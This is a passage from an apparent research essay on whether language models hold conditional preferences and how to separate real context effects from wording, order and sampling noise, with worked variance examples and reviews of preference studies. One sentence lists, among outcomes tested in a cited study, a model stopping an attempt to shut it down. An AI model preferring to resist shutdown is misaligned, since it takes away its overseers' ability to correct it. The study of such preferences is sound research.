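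This protects decision theory from Broome's argument, but we still need to know which description of the options to use. Mamou accepts that the dispute about what it is rational to want could start again when we choose that description. Researchers testing a model can't avoid this choice, because they have to decide whether two prompts offer the same options.

A less judgmental approach, which Mamou attributes to the philosopher James Dreier, is to ask whether Maurice himself cares about the difference. We could ask him to compare staying home after turning down Rome with going mountaineering. He can never face this choice in real life, but if he prefers staying home, that supports his claim that Hm is worse than Hr because of the option he turned down. If he hadn't noticed the cycle, or had noticed it and didn't care, Dreier would call him irrational.

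Mamou objects with the case of Mauricette, who makes the same three choices for different reasons. She loves skiing, so she prefers mountaineering to home, and she likes Rome even more. But going to Rome when she could have stayed home makes her homesick. She would fail Dreier's test because she prefers skiing to any evening at home, yet her preferences seem as reasonable as Maurice's. To judge her fairly, we would have to ask about Rome too, and in general about every option in every pairing. This makes the test laborious but doesn't seem to refute it, especially for a language model, which can answer thousands of hypothetical questions. The bigger problem with models is that we would be relying on answers from a system whose answers we already have reason to doubt.

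### When only the description changes

The standard example of a preference that depends on wording is the disease problem in Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They asked 152 people to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people. Program A would save 200 people. Program B had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. Of those asked, 72% chose A.

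A second group read the same story with the programs described in terms of deaths. Under Program C, 400 people would die. Under Program D, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Only 22% chose the certain outcome, and 78% took the gamble.

Of the 600 people, 200 live and 400 die under both A and C, and the odds are the same under B and D. Different people answered the two versions, so the experiment didn't show that any individual was inconsistent. But if the groups were alike, at least half of the people (72% minus 22%) would have chosen the certain outcome in one version and the gamble in the other.

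Maurice can point to a difference between his two evenings at home, and the guest to an empty basket. A comparable difference is much harder to find in the disease problem. If the people choosing care only about who lives and who dies, both a supporter of Broome's principle and a moderate Humean could call the pattern inconsistent.

Even this case is open to some doubt. Mamou asks whether "be saved" and "not die" are equivalent for the people answering. Program A's description doesn't mention the other 400 people, so a reader could take it to mean that at least 200 will survive. Anyone who read it this way would have a good reason to prefer A to C. A researcher can check this by stating in each version how many people will live and how many will die. If the effect disappears, the original wordings probably conveyed different information.

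The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez goes further, arguing that some framing effects are rational even when the person knows that both descriptions are of the same thing, because each description brings out different reasons. In one of his examples, from Greek myth, Agamemnon has to sacrifice his daughter Iphigenia or his fleet can't sail to Troy. He prefers following the will of the goddess Artemis to failing his ships and his people, and he prefers failing them to murdering his daughter. But he knows that following Artemis's will and murdering his daughter are the same act. Bermúdez calls preferences like these quasi-cyclical and thinks they can be a reasonable response to a situation with several sides.

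If Bermúdez is right, decision theory has to give up extensionality, the principle that preferences shouldn't depend on how we describe the options. Critics think there are easier ways to explain Agamemnon's case. Weisel and Zultan (2022), in *Frames, trade-offs, and perspectives*, argue that Bermúdez confuses preferences over outcomes with preferences over aspects of outcomes. Agamemnon likes one aspect of the sacrifice and hates another, which doesn't amount to ranking the sacrifice both above and below the alternative. *Ceteris paribus preferences, rational farming effects, and the extensionality principle* (2022) treats his preferences as holding only when other things are equal. It adds that if frames are among the things people choose, some framing effects can be rational without threatening extensionality.

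The critics seem right about the final choice. Agamemnon can't both sacrifice his daughter and spare her, so at some point he has to weigh everything together. But Bermúdez's point still matters for testing, because most prompts present only one side of a situation. A user might describe a short code review as saving a busy colleague's time, or as leaving out the rare cases in which the code fails. An assistant that chose the short review after the first description and the long one after the second might be responding to two real considerations. We could put both descriptions in one prompt and try them in each order. If the assistant chooses the short review both times, that is better evidence of its overall preference than its answer to either original prompt. In the disease problem, by contrast, it is unclear what new reason the word "die" brings out, since anyone who knows that 200 out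 of 600 people will be saved can work out that the other 400 will die.

### Frames and ancillary conditions

Economists have developed formal theories of choices that depend on how the options are presented. Salant and Rubinstein (2008) write a choice problem as a pair (A, f), where A is the set of options and f is the frame. An extended choice function c(A, f) gives the option the agent chooses from A in frame f. They define a frame as observable information that is irrelevant to a rational assessment of the options but still affects the choice. Their examples include the order of names on a ballot and the option an online shop marks as the default.

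Choices can depend on a frame, such as the order of the options, and still be evidence of what the agent values. In one model, which goes back to Herbert Simon, the agent reads down a list and takes the first option that is good enough. If nothing is good enough, it takes the last. Suppose a language model worked like this in a forced choice between two options. It would take the first option when both were good enough and the second when neither was. When only one was good enough, it would take that one in either order. Picking the same letter in both orders could then mean that the model found both options acceptable or both unacceptable, rather than that it was indifferent between them. This is only a possibility, but a researcher could test it by adding an option that the model reliably rejects.

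The formal theory doesn't distinguish between wording and context. In Salant and Rubinstein's salient consideration function, each frame triggers its own ranking, and the agent picks the highest-ranked option. This describes an assistant that prefers short reviews and long essays equally as well as one that prefers to answer blunt requests briefly and polite ones at length. The two cases differ only because the definition of a frame excludes relevant information.

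Salant and Rubinstein illustrate this with a matchmaker who chooses a man from a set A for a particular woman f. The choice depends on the woman, but she isn't a frame, because matching a man with one woman is a different outcome from matching him with another. Their notation could represent her as a frame, but they exclude such cases from their theory. Likewise, the type of writing, whether code review or essay, isn't a frame, because a short review and a short essay are different outcomes.

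Salant and Rubinstein also prove a version of the triviality problem. If an observer sees which options an agent sometimes chooses from each set but can't see the frames, some choice function with frames will fit any observations. They prove this by inventing one frame for each option. In the frame for x, the agent picks x from any set where the observer has seen it chosen, and otherwise picks something else the observer has seen chosen from that set. Together, these frames reproduce the data exactly.

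Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, independently developed a similar theory, with "ancillary conditions" in place of frames. These are features of a choice situation that may affect behavior but that a social planner, who judges what is good for the chooser, treats as irrelevant. They include the time of the choice, how the options are presented and which option is labeled the status quo. Salant and Rubinstein's definition depends on what is relevant to a rational assessment of the options, while Bernheim and Rangel leave that judgment to an outside evaluator, who in tests of language models is usually the researcher.

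Bernheim and Rangel study what we can conclude when an agent's choices vary. Roughly, they say that an agent unambiguously chooses x over y, written xP\*y, if it never chooses y when x is available. Under weak assumptions P\* contains no cycles, so we can use it to judge what is better for the agent without overruling the agent's choices. Salant and Rubinstein are wary of this use because they think that what people choose is separate from what is good for them.

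For the two assistants, P\* depends on how we describe the options. If we treat the task as an ancillary condition, neither assistant unambiguously chooses short answers over long ones. If we treat the task as part of the option, the assistant that cares about the task unambiguously chooses short reviews over long ones and long essays over short ones, while the assistant swayed by phrasing still has no unambiguous choices. We want this result, but we got it by deciding to count the task, and not the phrasing, as part of the option.

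P\* is also very strict. One stray choice of y is enough to rule out an unambiguous preference for x, and language models that sample their answers often make stray choices. A model that chose the short review 99 times out of 100 would have no unambiguous preference for it.

### Requirements on an admissible condition

These theories leave the choice of conditions to whoever applies them. Three requirements would rule out most bad conditions: the condition should be relevant to the object of the desire, the researcher should state it before seeing the data, and it should extend to new cases.

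A condition bears on the object of a desire if it changes what the agent would be getting. An apple is the same fruit whether or not it is the last, but taking the last one deprives someone else. The requirement excludes features that only cause the agent to want something. *A cause of preference is not an object of preference* (Broome, 1993) argues that welfare economists sometimes confuse the causes of a preference with its objects. If a polite request causes an assistant to prefer a long review, it doesn't follow that the assistant wants long reviews for polite people.

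This requirement relies on someone to judge what makes a difference, so the objection to Broome's principle applies here too. Parfit imagined a man who cares about pain in the usual way, except that he doesn't care about pain on any future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain on Wednesday. Pain feels the same on both days, so the condition on his preference seems to fail the requirement, yet the preference may well be genuine. An AI system could have equally strange concerns, and a researcher who insisted on sensible conditions would dismiss them as artefacts.

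A better test is whether the system pursues the strange outcome by different means. The man would phone, write or bribe the receptionist to move an operation to Tuesday. With a model, a researcher can swap the answer labels to check whether it merely tends to answer "A". If the strange condition still affects the system's choices after such changes, it should count as part of a desire, even if nobody can see the point of it.

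Wording can also be relevant to the object of a preference because it conveys information. A curt request, for example, suggests that the user is in a hurry. The researcher can test whether this explains shorter reviews by adding that the user has all afternoon to read the review. If curt requests still get shorter reviews, the assistant probably isn't inferring that the user is in a hurry, though it might be inferring something else, such as a dislike of long answers.

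Stating the condition before the experiment prevents researchers from inventing a frame or norm to fit the choices they observe. Stating it early doesn't help if the condition is vague. "The assistant prefers brevity where brevity is appropriate" would fit almost any set of choices, even if it had been published a year before the experiment. A long list of precise conditions isn't much better, since one of them may fit by luck.

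A desire can also exist before anyone states its condition. Maurice may have been afraid of looking like a coward all his life and mentioned it only when someone challenged him. Requiring conditions to be stated in advance is a sensible rule about evidence, but it would be a poor way to define a conditional desire. A researcher who discovers a condition in one set of choices can still state it and then test it on a new set.

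Maurice's explanation makes predictions about new cases. If he minds looking like a coward, he should also agree to go white-water rafting rather than stay home. He should also feel free to stay home if nobody will know about the invitation. If he turns down the rafting, or goes mountaineering even when no one would find out, we should doubt his story. This seems a better test than asking him to rank evenings at home, because it relies on choices he can actually make.

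But artefacts such as a habit of choosing the first option also extend to new cases, so even when a pattern does, we still have to ask whether the condition bears on the object. Some genuine desires also apply in very few cases. Alice's wish to have "Heroes" played at her funeral, for example, applies only once.

The scope of a condition is also unclear. Suppose an assistant writes short reviews of Python code, and we want to predict how it will review a legal contract. If it prefers brevity when the text is code, we have no reason to expect a short review of the contract. If it prefers brevity when the reader is busy, a busy lawyer should get a short review too. A long review for the lawyer would count against only the second condition, so researchers need to say beforehand which cases a condition covers. They can narrow the condition after a failure, to code alone or to Python alone, but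 each narrower version must be tested on new cases. If they narrow it after every failure, they will end up with a list of the choices they have already seen.

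## Separating conditional structure from noise in choice data

Suppose a researcher states in advance that an assistant prefers short answers when the task is a code review. To test this, she can use a crossed design, which combines every context with every wording and every option order, and samples each combination repeatedly. If she compared only one prompt about a code review with one about an essay, she couldn't tell whether a difference in choices came from the task or the wording.

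### The crossed design

Testing one pair of options in two contexts, with four wordings in each, both option orders and ten samples of every prompt, produces 160 answers. Each of these four factors isolates one source of variation.

Repeating an identical prompt isolates random variation. Swapping the order of the options isolates position bias, which can be much larger. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), a set of political science replications, sent 493 identical requests a second time and got the same winner in 98.6% of cases. Swapping the order changed the winner in 8.8% of pairs in one study and 8.5% in another. The model favoured the second option in one of these studies and had almost no position preference in the other, so a position correction estimated from one set of questions may not suit another.

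The order in which options appear can have a large effect on a measured preference. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) examines tests in which models choose between texts, some written by other models. In the runs with a record of position, order decided about four in ten choices. Because every pair appeared in both orders, this mostly pulled the measured preferences towards 50%. Excluding the pairs decided by order changed a result by 14.5 percentage points on average, and in one case by 42.

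Researchers can measure sensitivity to wording by asking a question in several ways within one context, provided every version means the same thing, which is difficult to guarantee. In *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, Kunievsky and Evans (2025) made paraphrases by translating each prompt through a chain of dissimilar languages and back into English. They used GPT-4.1 to filter out paraphrases whose meaning had changed, and had people check that the rest largely kept the original meaning. They acknowledge that small shifts in framing may remain. Averaging over wordings, orders and samples then leaves the difference between contexts.

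Using the same wordings in every context, if they fit, lets researchers distinguish a general habit, such as answering polite requests at length, from the effect of a phrase that lengthens code reviews but shortens feedback on essays. "Could you look over this?", for example, works for both a function and an essay. *Brittlebench* (2026), a test of how much prompt changes affect accuracy, instead nests the altered versions within each test item. A nested design measures how much wording matters in total but can't make this distinction.

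### Two assistants with the same average

Here are the underlying rates at which two imaginary assistants choose a short answer over a long one.

| | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Wording 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, code reviews | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| A, essays | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| B, code reviews | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.50 |
| B, essays | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.50 |

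Both assistants average 0.50 overall. To see where they differ, we can split the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean.

For A, the two context averages are each 0.4 away from 0.50, so the variance between contexts is 0.4² = 0.16. Within code reviews, the results for the four wordings differ from their average of 0.90 by 0, 0.05, −0.05 and 0. The squares of these differences add up to 0.005, and dividing by four gives 0.00125. Essays give the same figure, so A's wording variance is 0.00125.

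For B, both context averages are exactly 0.50, so the variance between contexts is zero. Within code reviews, the differences from the average are 0.4, −0.4, 0.3 and −0.3. Their squares add up to 0.5, and dividing by four gives a variance of 0.125. The variance within essays is also 0.125.

A single answer also varies at random. If we count a short answer as 1 and a long one as 0, then on a prompt where an assistant chooses short at rate p, its answers have a random variance of p(1 − p). This averages 0.08875 for A and 0.125 for B. The context, wording and random parts add up to 0.25 for each assistant, which is the variance of any yes-or-no choice that averages 50%. Context accounts for 64% of the variance in A's individual answers and wording for 0.5%. For B, context accounts for none of it and wording for half.

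If the four wordings are the same phrases in both tasks, B has almost no habit that holds across tasks. Averaged over the two tasks, its rates for the four wordings are 0.55, 0.50, 0.45 and 0.50, a variance of only 0.00125. The other 99% of its wording variance comes from phrases that raise its rate in one task and lower it in the other. Knowing that B answers a certain phrase briefly in code reviews would therefore be misleading for predicting how it answers that phrase in essays, and vice versa.

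### What 20 samples per prompt add

The researcher has to estimate these rates from counts, such as 17 short answers out of 20. If she takes ten samples in each order and order makes no difference, the sampling error in each observed rate has a variance of p(1 − p)/20, which averages 0.0044 for A and 0.00625 for B.

For B this hardly matters, because its real wording variance is 20 times as large. For A, the sampling error is more than three times as large as the real wording variance of 0.00125. If she calculated A's wording variance directly from the observed rates, she should expect about 0.0046. This is less than the sum of the two because about a quarter of the sampling error moves the average of the whole context instead of spreading the wordings apart. She might then conclude that A is nearly four times as sensitive to wording as it really is.

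She can correct for this by using the repeated samples to estimate the sampling variance and subtracting its expected contribution. For an observed rate r, r(1 − r)/19 is an unbiased estimate of that variance. More samples would also help, but she would need 71 per prompt just to make A's sampling variance as small as its wording variance.

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) advises against resampling the same questions once the sampling variance is small compared with the variance between questions, because further samples barely improve the estimate of the average. By this rule, 20 samples are plenty for both assistants, but measuring A's small sensitivity to wording as well as its average requires more.

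### Why temperature zero doesn't remove sensitivity to wording

Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove random variation, and gives the example of a true-or-false test on which a model's chances of answering correctly are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The variance between questions is 1/12. At temperature zero, each chance above one half becomes 1 and each below it becomes 0, which triples the variance between questions to 1/4.

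The same rounding affects our two assistants if they answer with a single letter. Assistant A chooses short for every code review and long for every essay. Assistant B's rates become 1, 0, 1, 0 for code reviews and 0, 1, 0, 1 for essays. B's random variance falls to zero, but its wording variance rises from 0.125 to 0.25.

The reason is clear from how *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* writes the value of each possible answer:

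U = u(x) + τε

Here x is the prompt, u(x) is the number the model computes for that answer, τ is the temperature, and ε is a random draw. Setting τ to zero removes the random term, but u(x) still depends on every word of the prompt.

Temperature zero can also make a trivial effect look large. An assistant whose rates for four wordings are 0.55, 0.45, 0.52 and 0.48 is close to indifferent, with a wording variance of about 0.0015. At temperature zero its answers are short, long, short, long, the same as B's answers to code reviews. Rounding also hides real differences, since rates of 0.60 and 0.95 both become 1. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) estimates random variation from ten samples of one wording, and wording variation from 30 prompt variants at temperature zero. This is a reasonable way to separate the two, but the rounding makes it risky to compare their sizes.

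*Detecting Inconsistency in AI Agents*, the documentation for PrefGraph, a software library for testing choices, describes a test in which GPT-4o-mini made workplace decisions, such as how to handle a job application. At temperature zero, its choices fitted a single strict ranking of the actions in 74% to 92% of set-ups, depending on the type of task. With one application, it chose a phone interview over putting the candidate on hold, but chose to hold when rejection was also on the menu. At a temperature of 0.7, only 8% to 12% of menus produced mixed answers over 20 repetitions, so the model was mostly contradicting itself in the same way each time. These contradictions came from changes to the menu, not to the wording, but they show that a model can give repeatable answers and still be inconsistent.

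### Variance shares and the number of wordings

Splitting variance in this way is the basis of generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972. Psychologists use it to decide how many raters, questions and occasions a test needs. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) adapts it to language models. Each thing that varies is a facet. A facet is random if its levels stand for a larger population, and fixed if the researcher cares only about the levels tested. Messing treats wordings as random, because users will phrase requests in ways nobody tested, and the model and temperature as fixed. Contexts are fixed if the claim is only about, for example, code reviews and essays, and random if it is about writing tasks in general.

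Dividing by four in the example treated the four wordings as the only ones that matter. If they are a sample from many possible wordings, we should divide by three, which raises B's wording variance to 0.167. With V wordings and R samples of each, the variance of a context's estimated average is

wording variance / V + random variance / (V × R)

More samples shrink only the second term. For B's code reviews, the formula gives these results:

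| Wordings | Samples of each | Total answers | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20 | 80 | 0.208 |
| 4 | 200 | 800 | 0.205 |
| 20 | 4 | 80 | 0.099 |
| 80 | 1 | 80 | 0.060 |

Collecting ten times as many answers to the same four wordings reduces the standard error by only about 0.3 percentage points, while spreading the original 80 answers over 20 wordings halves it. A researcher who treated the 80 answers to four wordings as independent would report a standard error of 0.06, less than a third of the correct figure.

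Using too few wordings can make B look like A. If the researcher happened to use only wordings 1 and 3, B would choose short for 85% of code reviews and 15% of essays, with a context variance of 0.1225 and a wording variance of 0.0025. With two wordings picked at random for each task, a 70-point gap like this appears once in 18 tries, but gaps of 30 to 40 points appear in 44% of tries. With one wording per task, B shows a gap of at least 60 points half the time. Sampling the same wordings more times would not reveal the mistake.

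A study needs more prompt wordings when wording has a larger effect on the results, so Messing recommends a small pilot to measure that effect. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, all the terms involving prompt wording accounted for just 2.7% of the variance in the estimated score. Preferences may well be more sensitive to wording, since they have no answer key. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) found that prompts accounted for 36% of the variance in the originality of 12 models' answers, but only 4% of the variance in the number of ideas they produced. However, some of those prompts set a persona and others restricted the format, so the figures combine the effects of context and wording.

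Kunievsky and Evans come closest to the calculation for A and B. They divide the variance of a model's answers into shares for what the user is asking, how the user phrases it, and everything else. They wrote 12 versions of each of 24 estimation tasks, changing details such as the income in a tax question, and phrased each version 10 ways. They then collected 25 answers to each phrasing. Differences in what the user was asking accounted for about 20% of the variance in two small LLaMA models and about 50% in three larger models.

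They also calculated the request's share of the explained variation, leaving out the random part. The small models scored higher on this measure, even though their answers barely changed with the request, because their answers barely changed with the phrasing either. Researchers studying preferences should likewise report the random part alongside any such ratio. The share for context also depends on which contexts the researcher chose. If A treats bug reports like code reviews, a study of just those two tasks would give context a share of nearly zero.

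### One utility model or one for each context

A Bradley-Terry model is simple to fit with only two options, because the gap between their scores is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of choosing the first option over the second. Pooling the contexts gives both assistants a gap of zero. Fitting each context separately gives A a gap of 2.2 in favour of short for code reviews and 2.2 in favour of long for essays, while B's gap stays at zero in both.

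*Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) uses a more compact model, in which each option has a baseline score plus an adjustment that depends on features of the prompt. If we code the task as x = 1 for code reviews and x = −1 for essays, the gap between short and long is b + cx. For A, b = 0 and c = 2.2. The pooled model is the special case in which c is zero, so the researcher can test whether allowing a nonzero c improves the fit by more than chance would. She should judge this on wordings that she left out of the fit, because extra parameters always improve the fit to the data used to estimate them.

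Pooling choices across contexts can also put the options in the wrong order. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) analyses people who compare chatbots and want different things in different tasks, such as concise answers in some and detailed ones in others. A single Bradley-Terry model treats these differences as noise. Suppose an assistant prefers long answers by 1 log-odds unit in three contexts and short answers by 4 in a fourth. On average, it prefers short answers by 0.25. But it chooses short answers 27% of the time in each of the first three contexts and 98% of the time in the fourth, an average of 45%, so the pooled model ranks long answers first.

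To avoid this, the researcher has to estimate the gap in each context, which requires repeated comparisons there. With only one comparison per context, adding more contexts may never be enough. Aiyer and Shao prove that a simple averaging method can need four times as many repeats per context to detect a difference in average utility that is half as large. Their better methods need only a fixed number of extra repeats each time the difference halves, and they prove that no method can improve on this rate of growth. Repeats are scarce when people do the comparing. For example, the chatbot-rating platform that Aiyer and Shao cite collected fewer than three votes per user. With a language model, each repeat takes just one more request.

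When a separate model is fitted to each context, scores can't be compared directly across contexts, because only the gaps between scores within a context are meaningful. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* gives the contexts a common reference point by fixing the outcome "no change" at zero in each one. Even then, a context that makes choices more random shrinks every gap without changing what the AI prefers. A change in the order of the options is therefore stronger evidence of conditional structure than a change in the size of the gaps.

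Even a separate model for each context may be too simple. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* tests whether one ranking plus noise can explain a model's choices. If it can, a model that picks X over Y and Y over Z at least half the time should pick X over Z at least as often as it makes either of those choices. The researchers asked which of two people a runaway car should kill. GPT-OSS 20B chose to kill a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured killing the old woman rather than the athlete. Violations like this remained when the researchers fixed the wording and the order, and a mixture of several rankings often predicted held-out choices better than a single ranking.

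They suggest that a model contains several perspectives and draws on one of them for each answer. The results on factual questions make me cautious about reading these perspectives as rival sets of values. Explaining OLMo 3 7B's comparisons of city populations took the equivalent of almost five rankings, and the method became less reliable in simulations at about that number. If nothing in the prompt indicates which ranking the next answer will follow, an operator still has to treat the variation as random.

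### Predicting choices the researcher hasn't seen

A fitted model that predicts choices well under one prompt may not do so under new wordings or contexts. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), all 28 sets of fitted scores predicted more than 85% of held-out comparisons. The held-out items were new pairs of outcomes, so this is good evidence that the scores describe how the models rank outcomes under the prompt used, but it doesn't show whether the models would rank them the same way under another.

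Someone who memorised the most common answer to each of the eight prompts would predict 90% of A's future answers to them and 85% of B's. If the prompt is worded in a new way, someone who knows the task can still predict A's answer about 90% of the time, but knowing the task doesn't help predict B's.

To test this with the existing data, the researcher can leave out one wording at a time and predict its rate from the rates of the other three in the same context. The root-mean-square error is 5 percentage points for A and 47 for B, compared with 40 for A and 35 for B when guessing 50% every time. Using the context therefore gives much better predictions than guessing for A, but worse ones for B.

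New contexts are a harder test. If A prefers brevity because the text is code, it should also choose short answers for bug reports and comments on a database query. The researcher should leave these tasks out entirely when she fits the model. She also needs new tasks that don't involve code, because an assistant that had started answering everything briefly would otherwise pass. The number of contexts matters more than the number of answers, because eighty answers about bug reports are still only one test of whether the condition extends to new tasks. With six new tasks, tossing a coin would correctly predict the assistant's favoured option in all of them only one time in 64.

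### If-then profiles

Psychologists developed another test for a similar problem with people. *Toward an Integrative Science of the Person* (Mischel, 2004) describes two people who are equally aggressive on average. One bullies those he has power over and is friendly to those with power over him, while the other does the opposite. If each pattern recurs across repeated observations, it can't be chance, but averaging each person's behavior would hide it. Researchers can apply the same test to language models without assuming that the models have personalities.

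Mischel and Shoda (1995), in *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality*, describe how researchers tested for conditional patterns in behavior at a summer camp for children aged 7 to 13. The researchers asked children and staff to describe others at the camp and noted the conditions included in these descriptions, such as "when someone teases him about his glasses". From these they chose five situations, including teasing by another child and praise from an adult. They then observed each child for an average of 167 hours and recorded how the child behaved in each situation compared with the other children. The resulting if-then profile might show, for example, that a child was more verbally aggressive than others if an adult gave a warning, but less aggressive than others if another child was friendly.

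To check that the profiles were stable, they split the occasions into two sets, drew up a profile from each and correlated the two. If the variation had been noise, the average correlation would have been about zero. It was 0.47 for verbal aggression, 0.41 for compliance, 0.28 for whining and 0.19 for friendly or helpful talk. All four were statistically significant, but the weaker ones would be of little use for predicting what a particular child would do.

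For a language model, the two sets should contain different wordings. Incidental details varied naturally at the camp because no two incidents of teasing were identical, but sending the same prompt again repeats every detail. If we build one profile from wordings 1 and 3 and another from wordings 2 and 4, A chooses short for 88% of code reviews and 13% of essays in the first profile, and for 93% and 8% in the second. B's profile reverses, from 85% and 15% to 15% and 85%.

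Two contexts are enough to show this reversal but not to calculate a useful correlation, because two points always lie on a straight line and the result is almost always 1 or −1. A study of a single model needs more contexts than the five at the camp, where the researchers could average over many children. Comparing each child with the others also removed whatever was typical of a situation to find what was distinctive about the child, which may not be the goal when studying models. If every assistant on the market is brief in code reviews, the same adjustment would erase that pattern, even though each assistant's preference would still be conditional. The raw rates are therefore the right data for deciding whether a preference is conditional.

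*Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) reports similar results for 20 patterns of behaviour. Models' profiles were reproducible within one type of prompt but shifted depending on whether the model was making a decision itself, giving advice or carrying out a task. An unstable profile is harder to interpret, because the model's behaviour may depend on a condition that the chosen contexts miss. Mischel and Shoda warn that behaviour won't vary in a meaningful way across situations that matter only to the researcher.

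### Searching through many conditions

A study with five contexts has ten pairs of contexts to compare. If it includes 50 outcomes, that makes 500 comparisons, and at the usual 5% threshold about 25 will look significant even if context has no effect. To correct for this, the researcher can require stronger evidence for each comparison or use a procedure that limits the expected share of false findings among those she reports. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing evaluation results, reanalysed a public ranking of models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring models were no longer significant after correction.

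Correcting for multiple comparisons works only if the researcher counts every condition she tried, which is difficult when she looks for one after seeing the answers. B chose short for four of its eight prompts and long for the other four. A yes-or-no feature with no connection to B's choices, such as whether the prompt contains a comma, has a 1 in 128 chance of separating the two groups perfectly. If she checked 100 unrelated features, she would have a 54% chance of finding at least one that did. She could then report that B prefers brevity whenever that feature is present, without exception. She should ask whether the feature is relevant to what B would be getting, and test it on new prompts with and without the feature, because a chance match will usually fail on them.

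### What a 50% rate can mean

A chooser that picks the short answer half the time has a total variance of 0.25, but the parts can be very different:

| Chooser | Context | Wording | Order | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 0.16 | 0.00125 | 0 | 0.08875 |
| Assistant B | 0 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Always picks the first option | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 50% on every prompt | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

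Even A's 50% depends on the mix of tasks. With three code reviews for every essay, its average would be 70%, although none of its preferences would have changed.

The last row fits both an indifferent model and one that ignores the options. The researcher can distinguish them by improving one option slightly, for example by adding that the short answer will also save the user some money. A model that is indifferent between the lengths but cares about the user's money should now choose the short answer nearly every time, while one that ignores the options will stay at 50%.

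## Experiments that keep the circumstances fixed

Some experiments change only how a question is asked, or how much of something is offered. A change of context can't explain the variation they find, so they are the most direct way to measure the noise in a model's preferences. Some researchers report stable value systems, while others report answers that shift when a rating scale is reversed. These results seem to conflict partly because the experiments ask about different things, and it is easier to be consistent when choosing between $5,000 and a coffee mug than between two similar cover letters.

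### Choices between very different outcomes

The best evidence for stable preferences comes from *Utility Engineering*, which used the forced choices described earlier. Mazeika and colleagues tested 23 models on 500 briefly described outcomes, such as receiving a ceramic mug, receiving $5,000 or stopping an attempt to shut the model down. These outcomes form 124,750 possible pairs, so they used a procedure that selects which pairs to ask about, about 9,000 by default. They then fitted a utility model and checked how well it predicted choices they had left out of the fit.

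The fitted scores predicted 92.0% of GPT-4o's held-out choices, compared with 50.3% for a program that answers at random. GPT-4o also chose the same outcome in an average of 90.3% of its replies to each pair. The random program's average was 58.7% rather than 50%, because 20 random answers rarely split evenly. Models that did better on MMLU, the general-knowledge test, tended to have more predictable preferences (a correlation of 0.76). Preference cycles like Maurice's fell below 1% in the largest models.

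Mazeika and colleagues also translated the questions, rephrased them and relabelled the options, and found that the fitted scores stayed much the same. In another check, they put the question after a bug report, some code and the model's attempted fix. None of this has any bearing on whether to prefer saving a child or saving a company's model from deletion, and the scores of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini barely moved. (*LLMs Contain Multitudes* found larger shifts in realistic deployments, but there the circumstances change too.)

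These results are strong evidence about the broad ranking but weaker evidence about close choices, because a correlation across hundreds of outcomes mostly reflects the large differences between them. A model could reverse its choice between a mug and a pen with every rewording, and its scores would still correlate almost perfectly as long as it ranked both well below receiving $5,000.

### Rating scales and neutral answers

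Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, reached a much less favourable conclusion using opinion surveys. They asked five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 questions, such as how important religion is in life. In one version, 1 meant "very important" and 4 meant "not at all important", and another version reversed the scale. They also varied whether the model had to reply with the number or the words.

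Both changes shifted the answers of all five models. On a scale from 0 to 1, the shift was often larger than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries in the human answers. A researcher who used only one version could therefore report that a model resembles people in one country when the other version would have shown it resembling people in another.

In a second experiment, the models judged pairs of job applicants' cover letters. GPT-4o had rewritten each letter in two contrasting tones, such as individualist and collectivist. Asking the models for two or three sentences of reasoning before they gave a rating significantly shifted their preferences on three of the six contrasts. The largest of these shifts was more than four times the largest shift from having them rate the letters separately instead of side by side.

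Khan and colleagues also told the models to answer as a hiring manager, a career coach or a job applicant, and counted the resulting shifts as instability because they thought these roles should agree on what makes a good letter. But a role is part of the context, and an applicant might care more than a manager about whether a letter sounds confident, so this part of the experiment is poor evidence of noise.

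Khan and colleagues' best-known result concerns exchange rates, which are the amounts of two outcomes that have equal value under a model's fitted scores. Mazeika and colleagues had reported that GPT-4o values lives in some countries above lives in others. Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rate its preference between saving one person from country A and one from country B, for every pair of 11 countries. On a four-point scale with no neutral answer, it favoured some countries. When they added "No preference" as a fifth point, it chose that answer for every pair.

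This shows that the forced choice matters, but it doesn't settle whether GPT-4o values the lives equally. *Utility Engineering* reports that models deny ranking lives when asked directly, so "No preference" could be a trained response to a sensitive question. The two groups also scored the answers differently, and Khan and colleagues only compared one life with one life, whereas exchange rates depend on comparing different numbers of lives. A better test would keep the neutral option and offer two lives in one country against one in another. A model that values lives equally should save the two, whichever country they are in. If GPT-4o still chose "No preference", that answer would look more like a trained response than a judgment of equal worth.

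Rating and choosing can also give different results. *STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) presented 5,144 dilemmas and social situations to 35 model configurations, most of them small or medium-sized open models. Each configuration rated the possible responses one at a time, then chose between them in pairs, with each pair shown in both orders. Among the 17 configurations with enough usable answers, the median agreement between choices and ratings was about 73%, where chance is 50%. This figure is conservative because a tie in the ratings counts as half an agreement. Ratings and choices were positively related in all 17, but only ten passed every statistical check set in advance.

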